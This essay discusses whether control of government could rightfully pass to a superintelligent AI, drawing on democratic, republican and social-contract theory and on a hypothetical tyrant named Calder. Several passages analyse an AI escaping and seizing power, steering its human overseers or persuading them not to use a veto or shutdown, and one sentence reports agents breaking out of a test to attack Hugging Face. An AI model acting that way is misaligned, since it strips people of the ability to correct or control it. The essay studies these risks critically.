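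A mistake by one generation of graders could pass to every later one. Bentham's Bulldog also admits that a perfect follower of Kant and a perfect utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree. In the podcast that Forethought summarised, the host, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that systems grading their successors would work as well as the plan needs. He and his guest also discussed the risk that graders would reject answers that seemed weird to humans and so lock in something mediocre.

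The other main proposal comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, with some relying more on intuition, for instance, and others more on simplicity. They would see which systems did best at mathematics, science and forecasting, where people can check the results, and then trust those systems about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog accepts the objection that sound moral conclusions may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and that success at forecasting might not reveal which systems have them. He would put more trust in answers that different systems agree on, but their agreement would be weaker evidence if similar training had given them the same blind spots.

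The conditions also conflict. A system with philosophical aptitude will sometimes hold moral views that people don't, but people would expect the same of a misaligned system. One reader asked why an AI aligned with human values would accept a morality that differed from them, and whether discovering that human values were wrong would make it misaligned. Suppose the system concludes that the suffering of wild animals matters so much that people should give up a tenth of their income to reduce it. An inspector who checks whether the system agrees with people would reject this conclusion even if it were correct, while one who checks the quality of its argument might accept it even if it were a clever mistake.

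Bentham's Bulldog says that if there are no moral truths to discover, the AI should work out a compromise among the values people would hold after ideal reflection. A reader replied that nobody has the data to do this. He had voted for Brexit, and people kept telling him why and were always wrong, so he didn't see how even a superintelligent AI could infer his values from his vote. Another reader suggested a census of values. A census might help with the values people hold now, but they can't report what they would value after long reflection they haven't done.

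Coherence is easier to measure. Lazar's team wrote 100 sets of seven statements, each set running from a smaller to a larger amount of something that matters, such as saving ten people and then a hundred. They repeatedly asked models to choose between these statements and unrelated ones. A coherent model should favour a statement more often as the amount rises. A model with no alignment training scored 10 per cent, and the best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent. The best models did better on subjects close to their alignment training, which is worrying because an AI ruler would constantly face unfamiliar subjects.

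Even careful testing can't fully show how an AI would govern. An AI that runs a company well hasn't had the power to arrest its critics, so its record doesn't show whether it would use that power. Advising a government gives more relevant evidence, but people can overrule an adviser, so the AI's conduct in that role may not show how it would behave if they couldn't overrule it.

One reader worried that states and companies could capture a government of AI systems, because they can rewrite the systems' minds. Bentham's Bulldog answered that AI systems under the influence of states or corporations presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and he wants a handoff only to virtuous ones. The reader replied that the owners could make a system virtuous to encourage a handoff and then seize control of it. Even a perfect inspection before the handoff wouldn't reveal that plan, because the system would be virtuous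 at the time.

The directors in the Calder case could test the system for coherence within a few weeks, and perhaps ask some philosophers to question it. But most of the people with enough access to check its alignment would be the directors' own employees.

### Knowing best and being boss

Suppose an AI passed every test and would decide better than any government. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a ruler would have a right to rule, though they usually had educated people in mind rather than machines. They call rule by those who know most "epistocracy".

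The philosopher Jason Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, defends a moderate version, in which only people who can show some political competence may vote. He starts from jury trials. If jurors convicted a man without paying attention to the evidence, or because he was a Muslim, Brennan thinks it would be unjust to enforce their verdict even if it happened to be correct. He argues that people who impose momentous decisions on others by force owe it to them to decide competently and in a morally reasonable way. Voters make such decisions too, so he holds them to the same standard.

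Under epistocracy, an exam might determine who can vote. The Cato Institute describes another form, in which a council of knowledgeable people could veto any democratic decision. A post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians acknowledges that nobody has tried the most promising forms of epistocracy, but argues that if any of them, flaws included, performed better than democracy, people should adopt it. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar claim about AI.

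Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what to do. He denies that this knowledge gives them authority, meaning the moral power to require others to act by commanding them. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

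His best example is religion. If those who know the truth should rule, and one religion is true, then its followers should rule everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt it. Most people reject that conclusion, including many who are sure their own religion is the true one.

He proposes that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. People who think their race should rule the others don't have a qualified point of view, so their objections carry no weight. But a point of view can be qualified without being correct. He thinks an atheist's objection to a government that justified its power by Catholic doctrine would count even if the pope did know God's will.

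In Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund applied this to the educated. They may know more, but they may also share a bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good. Researchers can correct for biases they know about, such as those of race and class, and still miss others. Estlund needs to show only that a reasonable citizen could suspect such a bias, not that one exists.

In *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replied that majorities also boss people around, and that it is more arrogant to do so without knowing better. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agreed that majorities boss people just as a panel of experts would, but he thinks some bosses can be legitimate.

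In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) compares democracy with a jury trial to explain why a majority might have authority. A jury's verdict normally binds people even when it is mistaken, so a jailer may not release a prisoner just because he privately thinks the jury was wrong. The verdict is binding partly because trials are fairly good at finding the truth, and people with very different beliefs can see that they are. If fairness were all that mattered, a coin toss would do just as well. Estlund thinks democracy has authority for the same reasons, even if a more accurate method exists.

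Brennan thinks he can avoid the fallacy. In a comment on Econlib (2011), he explained that he treats someone's incompetence as a reason not to force others to accept that person's power, but doesn't treat expertise as a reason to give anyone power. He concedes that epistocracy seems to fail Estlund's requirement, but thinks letting everyone vote is even more unjust.

### Whether the dispute covers an AI

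Brennan's argument supports AI rule less than it first seems to. He requires only that rulers be sufficiently competent, and a competent surgeon doesn't become incompetent because a better one joins the hospital. His argument therefore doesn't support the claim, which Bentham's Bulldog might make, that everyone is incompetent next to a superintelligent AI. Brennan's principle counts against Calder, who imprisons people in defiance of the courts, but it would count equally against an untested AI, and it gives no reason to choose any particular replacement.

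Estlund's objection applies to an AI too, probably more strongly than to educated voters. Even if she accepted every published test result, a reasonable citizen could suspect that a company had trained the system to serve the company's interests, or that the system had a fault nobody had found. The directors can't answer her by proving that their system is wise if the proof depends on evidence that only they can inspect.

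She might not be able to doubt it forever. Most people accept a weather forecast without asking about the forecaster's politics, because anyone can check it the next day. If an AI had warned of floods correctly for thirty years, rejecting its warnings might no longer be reasonable, and perhaps everyone could accept letting it decide when to close the flood barriers. It is much harder to see how a record could settle a dispute about abortion or inheritance tax, since people with different values would disagree about which of the AI's past decisions had been right. So Estlund's requirement could permit a narrow handoff well before it permitted a general one.

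Estlund's account of consent might even be used in an AI's favour. He argues that if it would be morally wrong to refuse consent to an authority, that authority binds people as though they had consented. Someone could say that it would be wrong to refuse an AI that prevented most wars and famines. But in Estlund's argument, refusal is wrong partly because people can recognise the procedure's merits from every qualified point of view. An AI whose merits were in reasonable dispute would not meet that condition, however great they were.

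*Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's requirement does not block every form of epistocracy. The article suggests a different reason why expertise might not justify more authority, which is that the options available may depend on who is choosing. For example, an elected government might be able to run a voluntary vaccination programme because people trust it enough to turn up. An AI that understood vaccines far better might find that people stayed at home, and then have to choose between coercing them and letting the disease spread.

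Bentham's Bulldog could accept all of this and still recommend a handoff. If the difference in results is as large as he thinks, an AI without the right to rule might be better than a legitimate government, much as Brennan prefers one unjust system to another he thinks is worse. That reply is more persuasive in the Calder case than it would be in an ordinary democracy, because Calder's claim to authority is weakening. But it justifies the handoff only as the lesser wrong, and it would fail if a decent government, or a shared arrangement that citizens could accept, became available.

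### The amateur and the chess champion

People could let the AI decide but keep a veto, to try to get the benefit of its judgement without giving up their authority. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this for a while, since a human and a chess program together could once beat a stronger program. He thinks a veto would later do harm, as it would if a beginner could veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, which would make Carlsen play worse.

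Whether a human veto over an AI's decisions does more harm than good depends on how harmful the AI's errors are. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, which is 100 errors. People review every decision and catch half of the errors, but they also block 10 per cent of the 9,900 good decisions. The veto therefore prevents 50 errors and blocks 990 good decisions, so it does more good than harm only if an error is more than 990 ÷ 50, or about 20, times as harmful as blocking a good decision.

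In routine work, an error rarely does that much harm. If the AI grants building permits, a wrongly granted one might be five times as bad as a wrongly refused one, and people would do better without a veto. The result changes if a few errors are catastrophic. Suppose blocking a good decision does 1 unit of harm and an ordinary error does 5, but one error in a hundred is a disaster, such as an unnecessary war, that does 10,000. The average error then does about 105 units of harm, and the veto prevents about 5,250 units while causing 990.

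The worst Carlsen can do at chess is lose a game, while a government can do far more harm. A player whose move is vetoed also has to make another one, whereas a government that can't start a war can usually carry on without one. And everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, but people disagree about what a government should achieve.

In politics, people also disagree about which goals to pursue. Interfluidity's *Authority minimization* (2024) illustrates this with an aeroplane. Passengers shouldn't fly it, but the pilot must take them where they contracted to go. If an emergency left a choice of final destinations, the passengers should vote. The pilot could still influence the vote by leaving out places she disliked. An AI that chose which options to present could influence its human overseers in the same way, even if they were free to reject any option it showed them.

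The calculation also depends on how good people are at telling errors from good decisions. Each row below again assumes 10,000 decisions.

| Case | Errors caught | Good decisions blocked | An error must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 990 | 20 times as much |
| The AI errs in 0.1% of decisions | 5 | 999 | 200 times |
| People catch 5% of errors | 5 | 990 | 198 times |
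| People catch 5% of errors and block 1% of good decisions | 5 | 99 | 20 times |

People might catch only 5 per cent of errors if they tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. This could happen if they had trained it on their own prejudices or relied on a briefing that it wrote. The average catch rate can also hide a failure to catch the worst errors. If people caught half of the ordinary errors in the example but none of the disasters, the veto would save only about 250 units and waste 990.

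An AI might instead argue well for everything, talking people out of blocking good and bad decisions alike, as in the last row. The veto would still be worthwhile at about the same cost ratio, but it would prevent only a tenth as many errors, so it would reassure people while giving them little protection. If the AI argued hardest for its worst decisions, the veto could become useless or even harmful.

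Bentham's Bulldog also objects that the good decisions people block would be more valuable than average. He expects people to accept the AI's advice where they already half agree with it and reject it where it would correct their worst moral errors. In the example, if each blocked decision meant losing 10 units of value rather than 1, an error would have to do about 200 units of harm before the veto was worth having. He may be right, but people would also be most likely to resist a mistaken AI when it recommended something that appalled them.

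People could avoid much of the veto's downside by using it rarely. They could let the AI's decisions about permits and drainage stand and review only those that might kill many people or that nobody could undo, such as starting a war or changing who controls the army. In many of these cases, delay also does less harm than a wrong decision would. An incoming attack is an exception, but people could authorise certain defences in advance.

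The figures depend on people using the veto to stop errors. If Calder held it, he could block every order to free the journalists and count each block as an error caught. A veto held jointly by judges and legislators would be harder to abuse, especially if it covered only the AI's most serious decisions and left the AI free to obey the courts on everything else.

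## Whether a benevolent AI ruler would still dominate people

A veto lets people stop an AI that has made a mistake. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to want a veto even over an AI that never makes mistakes. He works in the republican tradition, which is named after the Roman republic, not a modern party. Republicans in this sense think people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power over them, however gently that person uses it.

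### The kindly master

A slave whose owner likes her and never interferes with her might pick her own work, go where she wants and keep what she earns. Pettit thinks she is still not free, because her owner could stop all of it tomorrow, so she lives as she likes only with his permission. She would count as free if freedom meant only that nobody gets in your way.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines domination starting from single choices. Someone interferes with your choice if they remove an option, penalize it, deceive you about it or credibly threaten to do any of these things. They dominate you in that choice if they have the power to interfere more or less at will, even if they never do. His modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for talking about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time. Pettit says she has latitude but not liberty.

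He doesn't object to every such power. He is concerned with the basic liberties, the choices people need for a decent life in their society, such as speaking, associating with others and moving house. People are free if the law and social norms protect these choices well enough, and equally enough, that they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. People can be unfree without feeling oppressed. A woman who learned that a man had legally owned her for years would discover that she hadn't been free, even though she had been happy.

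Critics say this view makes people unfree because of things that merely might happen. Pettit answers that having a power differs from possibly getting one. A warlord with an army dominates you even if he is unlikely to use it, but a neighbour who might become a warlord does not. In the Calder case, a system that the directors had locked away might escape and seize power, and how much that risk matters depends on how likely it is. A system with the final say over the police already has the power, so citizens can object to that power as well as to the risk of misuse, and their objection to the power doesn't weaken as misuse becomes less likely.

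### Pettit's conditions and three rulers

States interfere with people by taxing and policing them, but Pettit thinks they can do so without dominating anyone if citizens control the state together and share that control equally. He names three powers that a state must not hold unchecked. The first is the power to keep people from leaving. The second is the power to treat similar people differently as it pleases, which citizens limit with general, public laws and independent courts. The third is the power to impose whatever laws it likes on everyone, which citizens limit by choosing who governs and by contesting decisions in court, in the press and through protests.

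He also offers a test of whether the controls are good enough. Suppose the government builds a prison next to your house. If the controls are good enough, you have good reason to think this was just tough luck, because a properly working system would have put the prison there even if no official disliked you.

Calder fails this test. The journalists can't blame their detention on bad luck, since the proper procedure resulted in an order for their release and the government keeps them in prison only out of hostility. Other citizens have more protection for now, because an election is coming and some police officers might refuse Calder's orders. With the company's system, he would no longer need those officers.

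Whether an operator-aligned AI leads to domination depends on who commands it. If it worked for a legislature that voters could remove and courts could overrule, it would dominate people no more than an efficient civil service does. If it worked for Calder or the directors, it would make them masters of everyone else.

A value-aligned AI is harder to judge. It would free the journalists, treat like cases alike and publish its reasons. Nobody would have grounds to suspect it of a grudge, so people it decided against might well accept that they had been unlucky. But Pettit wants citizens to be able to impose limits on their ruler. An AI that keeps to the rules because it approves of them is like an owner who chooses to give his slave Sundays off. It would also keep a law that nearly every citizen wanted to repeal if it thought they were wrong.

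Supporters could reply that respect for votes is a good value, so a good AI would give way. Perhaps it always would, but a slave could also win every argument with an owner who believed in letting her win, and the owner would still have power over her. Pettit's test is whether anyone could make the AI give way if it stopped wanting to. Human presidents obey courts partly out of conviction, but they also know that officials and police may turn on them if they don't. Pettit accepts that social pressure can sometimes be enough protection, but an AI that ran the police itself would face very little of it.

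### Rule by nobody in particular

Perhaps the slave objects mainly to having another person as her master. People don't feel humiliated by a traffic light, even though it stops them and they have no say in when it changes.

In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that republicans should welcome automated systems that apply the law in place of officials. Republicans like the rule of law because it makes people depend less on anyone's will. But when officials apply the law, they still decide whom to search and whom to release. Their example is police who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". Even if citizens had an equal say in adopting that standard and could appeal against each search, it is so vague that courts often defer to the officer, so the person stopped still depends on what the officer wants. With an automated system, people wouldn't depend on an official's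 moods or need to flatter anyone. On Pettit's own definition, only an agent can dominate, and Sparks and Jayaram don't think such systems are agents.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny gives a different reason to think that a machine can't be a master in the sense that matters. Kolodny (2022), in *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy*, conjectures that some common political complaints are about standing below another human being rather than about harm or violated rights. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, repeats that only natural individuals can be each other's superiors and inferiors. According to Sparks and Jayaram, he therefore sees an advantage in laws inherited from the dead, who can't be anyone's superiors, and in lotteries, which give everyone equal influence because nobody has any. By that standard, a country under an AI might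 be more equal than any democracy, since no citizen would have power over another.

The argument is quite strong in the Calder case. Calder's prisoners have lost their freedom of movement, and they also suffer the insult of having a man who is supposed to be their equal decide when they see their children, and perhaps expect thanks for it. If a machine held the same power, that insult at least would be gone.

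Pettit replies that people who complain of a master object mainly to his power, and only secondarily to his rank. His example is Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give the husband power over his wife. If inferiority were the whole problem, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well disposed towards Nora and regretting his power over her, but she would still need his permission.

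The automation that Sparks and Jayaram defend also differs from what supporters of a handoff want. The benefits they describe come mostly from fixed rules. They quote the republican theorist Frank Lovett, who argues that even harsh rules made by a dominant group reduce domination once the group publishes them and sticks to them. People can then plan their lives and no longer have to curry favour. Bentham's Bulldog instead wants an AI that reflects on each hard decision and revises its values when it finds good reason to. Such an AI would have more discretion than any police officer.

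### A system that its designers can change

Suppose the directors install their system to run the courts and police under published rules, then withdraw from public life. If they can still rewrite the rules and have every court using the new version within a day, everyone remains subject to their will.

Sparks and Jayaram accept this. They describe a bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. Nobody elected the bankers, customers can't contest the decisions, and the algorithm uses factors that not everyone could accept as relevant, so it only carries out what the bankers want. An automated government would avoid this fault only if the people's representatives introduced it, citizens could contest its decisions, and it used only factors that everyone could accept as relevant. The directors' system meets none of these conditions, even if it treats people politely.

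Kolodny's view counts against the directors as well. His complaint doesn't apply to laws made by the dead, because the dead can't amend them, but the directors are alive. In his replies to critics, Kolodny says that if some people have more opportunity than others to influence the frameworks that shape everyone's lives, they have power over the rest. He thinks the natural remedy is to give everyone equal influence.

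Another remedy would be to make the system impossible for anyone to change. All citizens would then be equally powerless over it, which seems to answer the complaint about inferiority. For Pettit this would be the worst design of all, because it would take away the last means of controlling the ruler. The two accounts agree about Calder and about meddling directors, but on this point they give engineers opposite advice. (Kolodny could still object to an unalterable system on other grounds. He thinks people also have claims against having their lives invaded and claims to have them improved, and a system that nobody could correct might fail on both.)

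### A system with purposes of its own

Sparks and Jayaram were thinking of red-light cameras and bail algorithms. They say it makes no sense to blame an automated process, but add in a footnote that this would be false of a highly advanced AI with something like a will, a prospect that seemed remote to them at the time. Their claim that automated systems can't dominate people also assumes that the systems have nothing like a will, so it would fail for such an AI too.

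Pettit defines an agent as a system that can reliably pursue a goal as circumstances change, guided by its picture of those circumstances. This definition doesn't require feelings or consciousness. Some agents only carry out ready-made plans, like lifeguards who have one drill for a swimmer caught in a current and another for a swimmer with cramp. Others make new plans for situations nobody foresaw, as the OpenAI agents did when they found their way out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Pettit adds that an agent must know it has the power to interfere before it can dominate anyone. An AI could hardly run a country without knowing it had that power.

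Kolodny could grant all of this and still deny that obeying the AI makes anyone inferior. But an AI ruler might make some of the people it ruled inferior to others. If it listened more to its engineers than to farmers, or more to people who were good at phrasing requests, the people it favoured would have more power than their neighbours. Kolodny describes a caste system as one in which a whole group of people stand above you, even though no particular person is your master.

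Sparks and Jayaram also ask why being sentenced by a machine feels wrong even when the sentence is fair. They suggest that a judge evaluates us and we can evaluate her in return, by blaming or resenting her, and she may mind. With a machine we can complain, but there is nobody to blame, much as with a clerk who has to follow the rules. An AI with purposes of its own might be a proper target for blame, which would restore some of what is missing, but it could also dominate people. So it may be impossible to have an AI ruler that can answer for what it does but can't dominate us.

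### When the ruler is always more capable

Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, thinks the gap in ability is itself the problem. He argues that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), he tests this on a fairly favourable case, in which a superintelligent system has a limited constitutional role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. The system is at least trying to do its job, and human institutions can suspend or dissolve it and must renew its mandate periodically.

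He evaluates it on six dimensions, each of which he first tries out on an existing institution.

| Dimension | What it asks | Existing example | Result for the superintelligent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | An algorithm used in criminal sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can others make it explain itself and face consequences? | Central banks | Technical progress might solve it |
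| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Technical progress might solve it, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and constrain it? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' challenges to EU proposals | Fails, but institutions might repair it |
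| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but institutions might repair it |

The two failures that Rost thinks institutions could repair are familiar problems of government. If the system did its first job well, legislatures would have good reason to keep giving it more, until they had little left to do. Legal limits enforced by an independent body might prevent this. Relying on one system also creates a single point of failure, which using several systems that check each other might fix.

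He doesn't think redesign can stop the system from dominating people. When an institution dominates people, the usual remedy is to replace its officials, narrow its mandate or strengthen its overseers. Legislators can restrain a central bank because they understand its work well enough to judge when to step in, and because the bank can't stop them. If the domination comes from a permanent gap in ability between the system and the people it governs, these remedies leave that gap in place. People could keep a legal right to override the system but lose the ability to exercise it.

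Rost adds that safeguards now work separately. A central bank, for example, can be secretive and still have to answer to a parliament that can replace its leaders. With a superintelligent system, every safeguard would depend on people being able to judge the system's work for themselves, so losing that ability would weaken them all at once.

Rost may be too quick to infer greater power from greater ability. A brilliant prisoner has no power over a dull jailer as long as the locks hold. If engineers could build a system that was unable to prevent its own shutdown, however clever it was, its power to interfere would no longer be unchecked. Rost lists shutdown among the problems that technical progress might solve, so an AI ruler's failure on non-domination looks less permanent than he suggests. But people would also have to know when to use the off switch, and a system much cleverer than they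 are could always offer a good reason to wait.

Rost considers the complaint that he rigged the result by taking his tests from democratic theory, and replies that existing institutions get mixed results on them. That shows that human institutions can score differently on the tests, but not that any superintelligent ruler could pass them. He also holds that failing any one of the six tests makes a proposal inadequate, while admitting that existing institutions don't fully meet all six. Calder, who ignores his courts, would fail several of the tests.

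### An AI that does what the public wants

An AI ruler might instead work out what citizens want and do that, which would make it less obvious that they were subject to a will other than their own. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, examine tools that use AI to summarise the opinions of large groups. They recommend these tools as an aid to public debate but oppose making the results binding. They cite Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a supercomputer interviews one voter and then decides who should run the country.

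There may be no single fact about what a group wants. In an example from Revel and Pénigaud, four voters rank three candidates in the order A, B, C. Two others prefer B, then C, then A, and one prefers C, then B, then A. If the candidate with the most first places wins, A wins with four of the seven. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, B beats A nine to eight. An AI that promised to do what these voters wanted would have to choose a method, and its choice would decide the result. In an ordinary election, people know the method beforehand and can count the votes themselves.

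Even if the AI gets the public's wishes right, Revel and Pénigaud think that a ruler who claims to match the people's will perfectly is more worrying than one who plainly falls short, because anyone who disagrees then seems to be opposing what they themselves want. If a minister says that the public supports a new tax, a citizen can call him a liar and stand against him at the next election. If an AI says so after analysing everything she has ever written, its analysis already includes her objections. Even if she would have voted for the decision, she can't make the AI change it if she changes her mind.

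Some of their other objections depend on the faults of present systems. They point out that language models give plausible but unreliable explanations of their own choices, and don't maintain the consistent character that people need in order to hold someone to account. Later systems might do better at both. But the worry about deference gets worse as systems improve. People give human leaders authority on conditions and can withdraw it, and Revel and Pénigaud ask who would be qualified to resist a judgement that everyone considered superintelligent. Patients can refuse a brilliant surgeon without being qualified to judge her, but individual citizens can't opt out of a war or a tax.

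### Exchanging one master for another

None of this rules out a handoff, because Calder dominates people too, and with the company's system he would do it more thoroughly than most tyrants have. A slave who can't get free has good reason to prefer a kind owner to a cruel one, though she would be wrong to think that the change had freed her.

Pettit's own account allows that comparison. He says that domination of a choice may always be bad as far as it goes, which leaves open that something else could matter more. He also treats domination as a matter of degree. He and Lovett accept in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that no protection can block interference altogether, and they ask for protections that make it as improbable as possible. An AI whose decisions citizens could contest, and whose rule they could end, might therefore leave them less dominated than Calder would.

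The objection does defeat one defence of a handoff, namely that people would have nothing to complain of if the AI treated them well. Bentham's Bulldog can still say that the gains would outweigh the domination, but he has to count the domination as a loss. That loss is much larger if the handoff is general and permanent, because a master's kindness is worth less the longer people have to rely on it. The objection also gives the directors a reason to prefer withholding the system, if they can keep it from Calder, because withholding it creates no new master.

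If they did hand over some decisions, someone would need the power to take them back, and that person or group might become the next master. Critics of Pettit raise the same problem about any body strong enough to check a state. Pettit answers that voters as a whole differ from a committee because they can act together only through existing plans, such as elections. Drivers who follow the rules of the road avoid collisions together, but those rules give them no way to gang up on cyclists. A committee that could redirect the AI could use it against the committee's enemies, whereas voters whose only joint power was to renew the AI's mandate every few years or let it lapse could end its rule without being able to use it against anyone. That would protect them only if the AI couldn't run the vote count and lost control of the police when its mandate ended.

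## Who could rightfully hand over control

Even if voters could renew an AI's mandate or let it lapse, somebody would first have to give it that mandate. In most countries, only the legislature, or the people voting under the constitution's rules, can change who makes the law. In the Calder case, the dangerous government could interfere with both, because Calder can threaten legislators and his officials would run any referendum. If he agreed to create an AI ruler at all, he would probably create one that took orders from him.

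The directors could bypass him and install their system themselves, but for the citizens that would be a coup. Owning the computers gives the directors no more right to govern than owning a tank factory would. So the people who want to prevent the danger have no legal power to authorise a handoff, and that power may lie with the people who pose the danger.

### What a bad government loses

John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689) describes political power as a trust. People give it to a government for certain purposes, mainly to protect their lives, liberty and possessions. A government that plainly works against those purposes forfeits the power, which returns to the people, "who may place it anew where they shall think best".

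Locke doesn't think this happens easily. He expects people to put up with great mistakes and many bad laws, and he doesn't allow anyone to use force who can still get redress from a court. It takes a long series of abuses that all tend the same way. He compares this to a voyage on which the captain keeps returning to a course for Algiers, where pirates sold captives as slaves, even if winds and leaks force him off it for a while. The passengers don't have to wait until they arrive to resist. Locke says that telling people they may resist only once they are in chains is mockery rather than relief.

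Whether Calder has gone that far is debatable. He holds only a few journalists, and Locke thinks an injustice to a few people rarely leads the rest to resist. But Locke makes an exception for cases where the precedent seems to threaten everyone, and he is especially concerned about rulers who use their power to block a remedy the law has granted. The journalists have won in court and are still in prison. On the other hand, the country still has a legislature and an election ahead. Locke says that if an executive uses force to stop the legislature from meeting, the people may restore it. So even if Calder had forfeited his office, the legislature would keep its powers and could try to remove him.

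If the whole government had forfeited its power, that power would return to the people who gave it. The directors are among those people, but so is everyone else in the country, and having a better machine doesn't give the directors a larger share of the power. The AI has no claim either, because it never gave the government any power.

Locke defines a usurper as someone who takes power by a route the law doesn't provide. Even if he leaves the form of government unchanged, a usurper has no right to obedience until the people are free to consent and do so. The directors would therefore be usurpers even if they kept the parliament and the courts and quietly gave their system the final say. If they asked the public to approve afterwards, when their system already ran the police, a yes vote would be poor evidence that people had felt free to say no.

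An elected legislature can't rightfully hand over control on its own authority either. Locke argues that the people gave it power "only to make Laws, and not to make Legislators", so it can't transfer that power to anyone else. He also says legislators breach their trust if they give anyone absolute power over the people. So a frightened parliament that put an AI above every law to save the country from Calder would forfeit its own power.

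This leaves the decision with the people, and Locke says they also judge whether their rulers have betrayed them. He says much less about how millions of people could reach a judgement when their usual institutions have broken down. Where no judge on earth remains, he says, they can only "appeal to Heaven", which in practice means fighting.

### Agreeing to be ruled

An AI could gain authority more directly if people agreed to obey it. In Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), people escape a war of everyone against everyone by agreeing with one another to authorise a sovereign to act for them all. The sovereign promises nothing in return, so the agreement would work even with an AI that couldn't make a contract. Hobbes also thinks that agreements made out of fear are binding, so citizens who chose the AI only because Calder terrified them would still have to obey it.

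In Hobbes's account, citizens authorize everything the sovereign does, so they can't accuse it of wronging them. They may resist if it tries to kill them, and their duty to obey ends if it can no longer protect them. But an AI that protected everyone perfectly would keep its authority indefinitely, even if it forbade them to publish or worship as they liked. Locke thought nobody sensible would agree to such terms, which he compared to taking care to avoid polecats and foxes but thinking it safe to be eaten by lions.

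Locke also argues that such an agreement would be void. Nobody can give away more power than he has, and nobody has arbitrary power over his own life, so nobody can give a ruler that power. The argument rests partly on Locke's belief that God requires people to preserve their own lives, a belief many readers won't share.

John Stuart Mill reached a similar conclusion in *On Liberty* (1859) without relying on God. Mill thought others should usually respect a person's choices about his own life because his freedom matters. But a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all use of his freedom after that one choice, so the usual reason for respecting his choices doesn't apply to it.

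A people that voted never to vote again would be doing something similar. The comparison is inexact because a slave loses control over nearly everything, while a citizen under a good AI could still choose her work, her friends and her religion, perhaps more freely than under Calder. People also often bind themselves sensibly, for instance by adopting a constitution that a bare majority can't change. Mill's argument is strongest against a handoff that is general and permanent, and very weak against one that people could end.

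Unlike a man who sells himself, people who vote for a handoff also commit those who vote against it. Losing a vote is normally easier to accept because the losers can try again, but a permanent handoff would take that chance away. Hobbes tells the losers to accept the result or remain at war with everyone else, but this threat gives us no reason to think they have consented.

Foreigners don't get a vote, even though an AI with the final say over the army could close a shared river or start a war. But any elected government could do the same, and few people think a country needs its neighbours' permission to hold an election. The objection becomes more serious as the AI's reach grows. If it could control other countries too, a majority in Calder's country would be a small minority of the people the AI ruled.

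Nor can anyone consent on behalf of people who haven't been born. Constitutions bind people who had no part in writing them, but those people can amend them. Locke argued that if people give power to a legislature and its successors forever, they can't take it back while that government lasts, unless it forfeits the power, but if they set a time limit, the power returns to them when the time is up. With a vote every ten years and a voting age of 18, a child born on the day of the handoff could first vote on it at 20.

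### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's account, set out fully in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), does not make authority depend on consent. He thinks authorities exist to serve people by helping them do what they already have good reason to do. Suppose two neighbours take a dispute about a fence to an arbitrator. She should decide it on the reasons that apply to them, such as where the old boundary ran and who paid for the posts. Once she has decided, they should follow her decision instead of going back over those reasons, because otherwise there was no point in asking her.

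Raz tests authority by whether people act better on their reasons by following its directives than by using their own judgement. He calls this the normal justification thesis. People have to treat the directives as binding, not as advice. Suppose an AI answers 95 out of 100 questions about safe building correctly, and a builder answers 70 correctly. If he follows the AI only when he agrees with it, he does what he would have done anyway and gets 70 right. He benefits only if he lets its answer replace his when they disagree.

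Even a very wise AI would have to pass this test separately for each subject and, in principle, for each person. Earning authority over flood defences would not give it authority over schools. An experienced structural engineer might also have less reason than the builder to defer to it.

In a 2006 essay, Raz added the condition that acting on the right reasons must be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself. Hardly anyone values choosing their own dose of an antibiotic, but part of the value of a woman's marriage is that she chose it, even if an AI might have chosen a better husband for her.

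Political decisions include both kinds. Decisions about speed limits and flood barriers are more like the antibiotic. Decisions about whether to allow assisted dying, or what to teach children about the country's past, are more like the marriage, at least if a people can value deciding for itself as a person can. Someone could object that one voter among 50 million decides almost nothing, so she loses almost nothing if an AI decides instead. A supporter of the procedural view of democracy would answer that her equal part in a shared decision was worth having, even though it was small.

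Mill thought that taking part in government also changes people. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagined a despot who was always wise and good. He expected the despot's subjects to lose interest in public affairs and, for lack of practice, the ability to think about them. If he was right, the AI's advantage over its citizens would grow partly because its rule had weakened their judgment, and Raz's test would become easier for it to pass.

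The test also doesn't help choose between two companies' systems if both would govern better than the citizens but they disagree about taxes. Raz thinks an authority that coordinates large numbers of people has to be one they follow. If so, power partly decides who has authority, and the directors who installed their system first would gain from having done so. The test would then not reliably separate a rightful AI ruler from a successful coup.

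### Putting it to a vote

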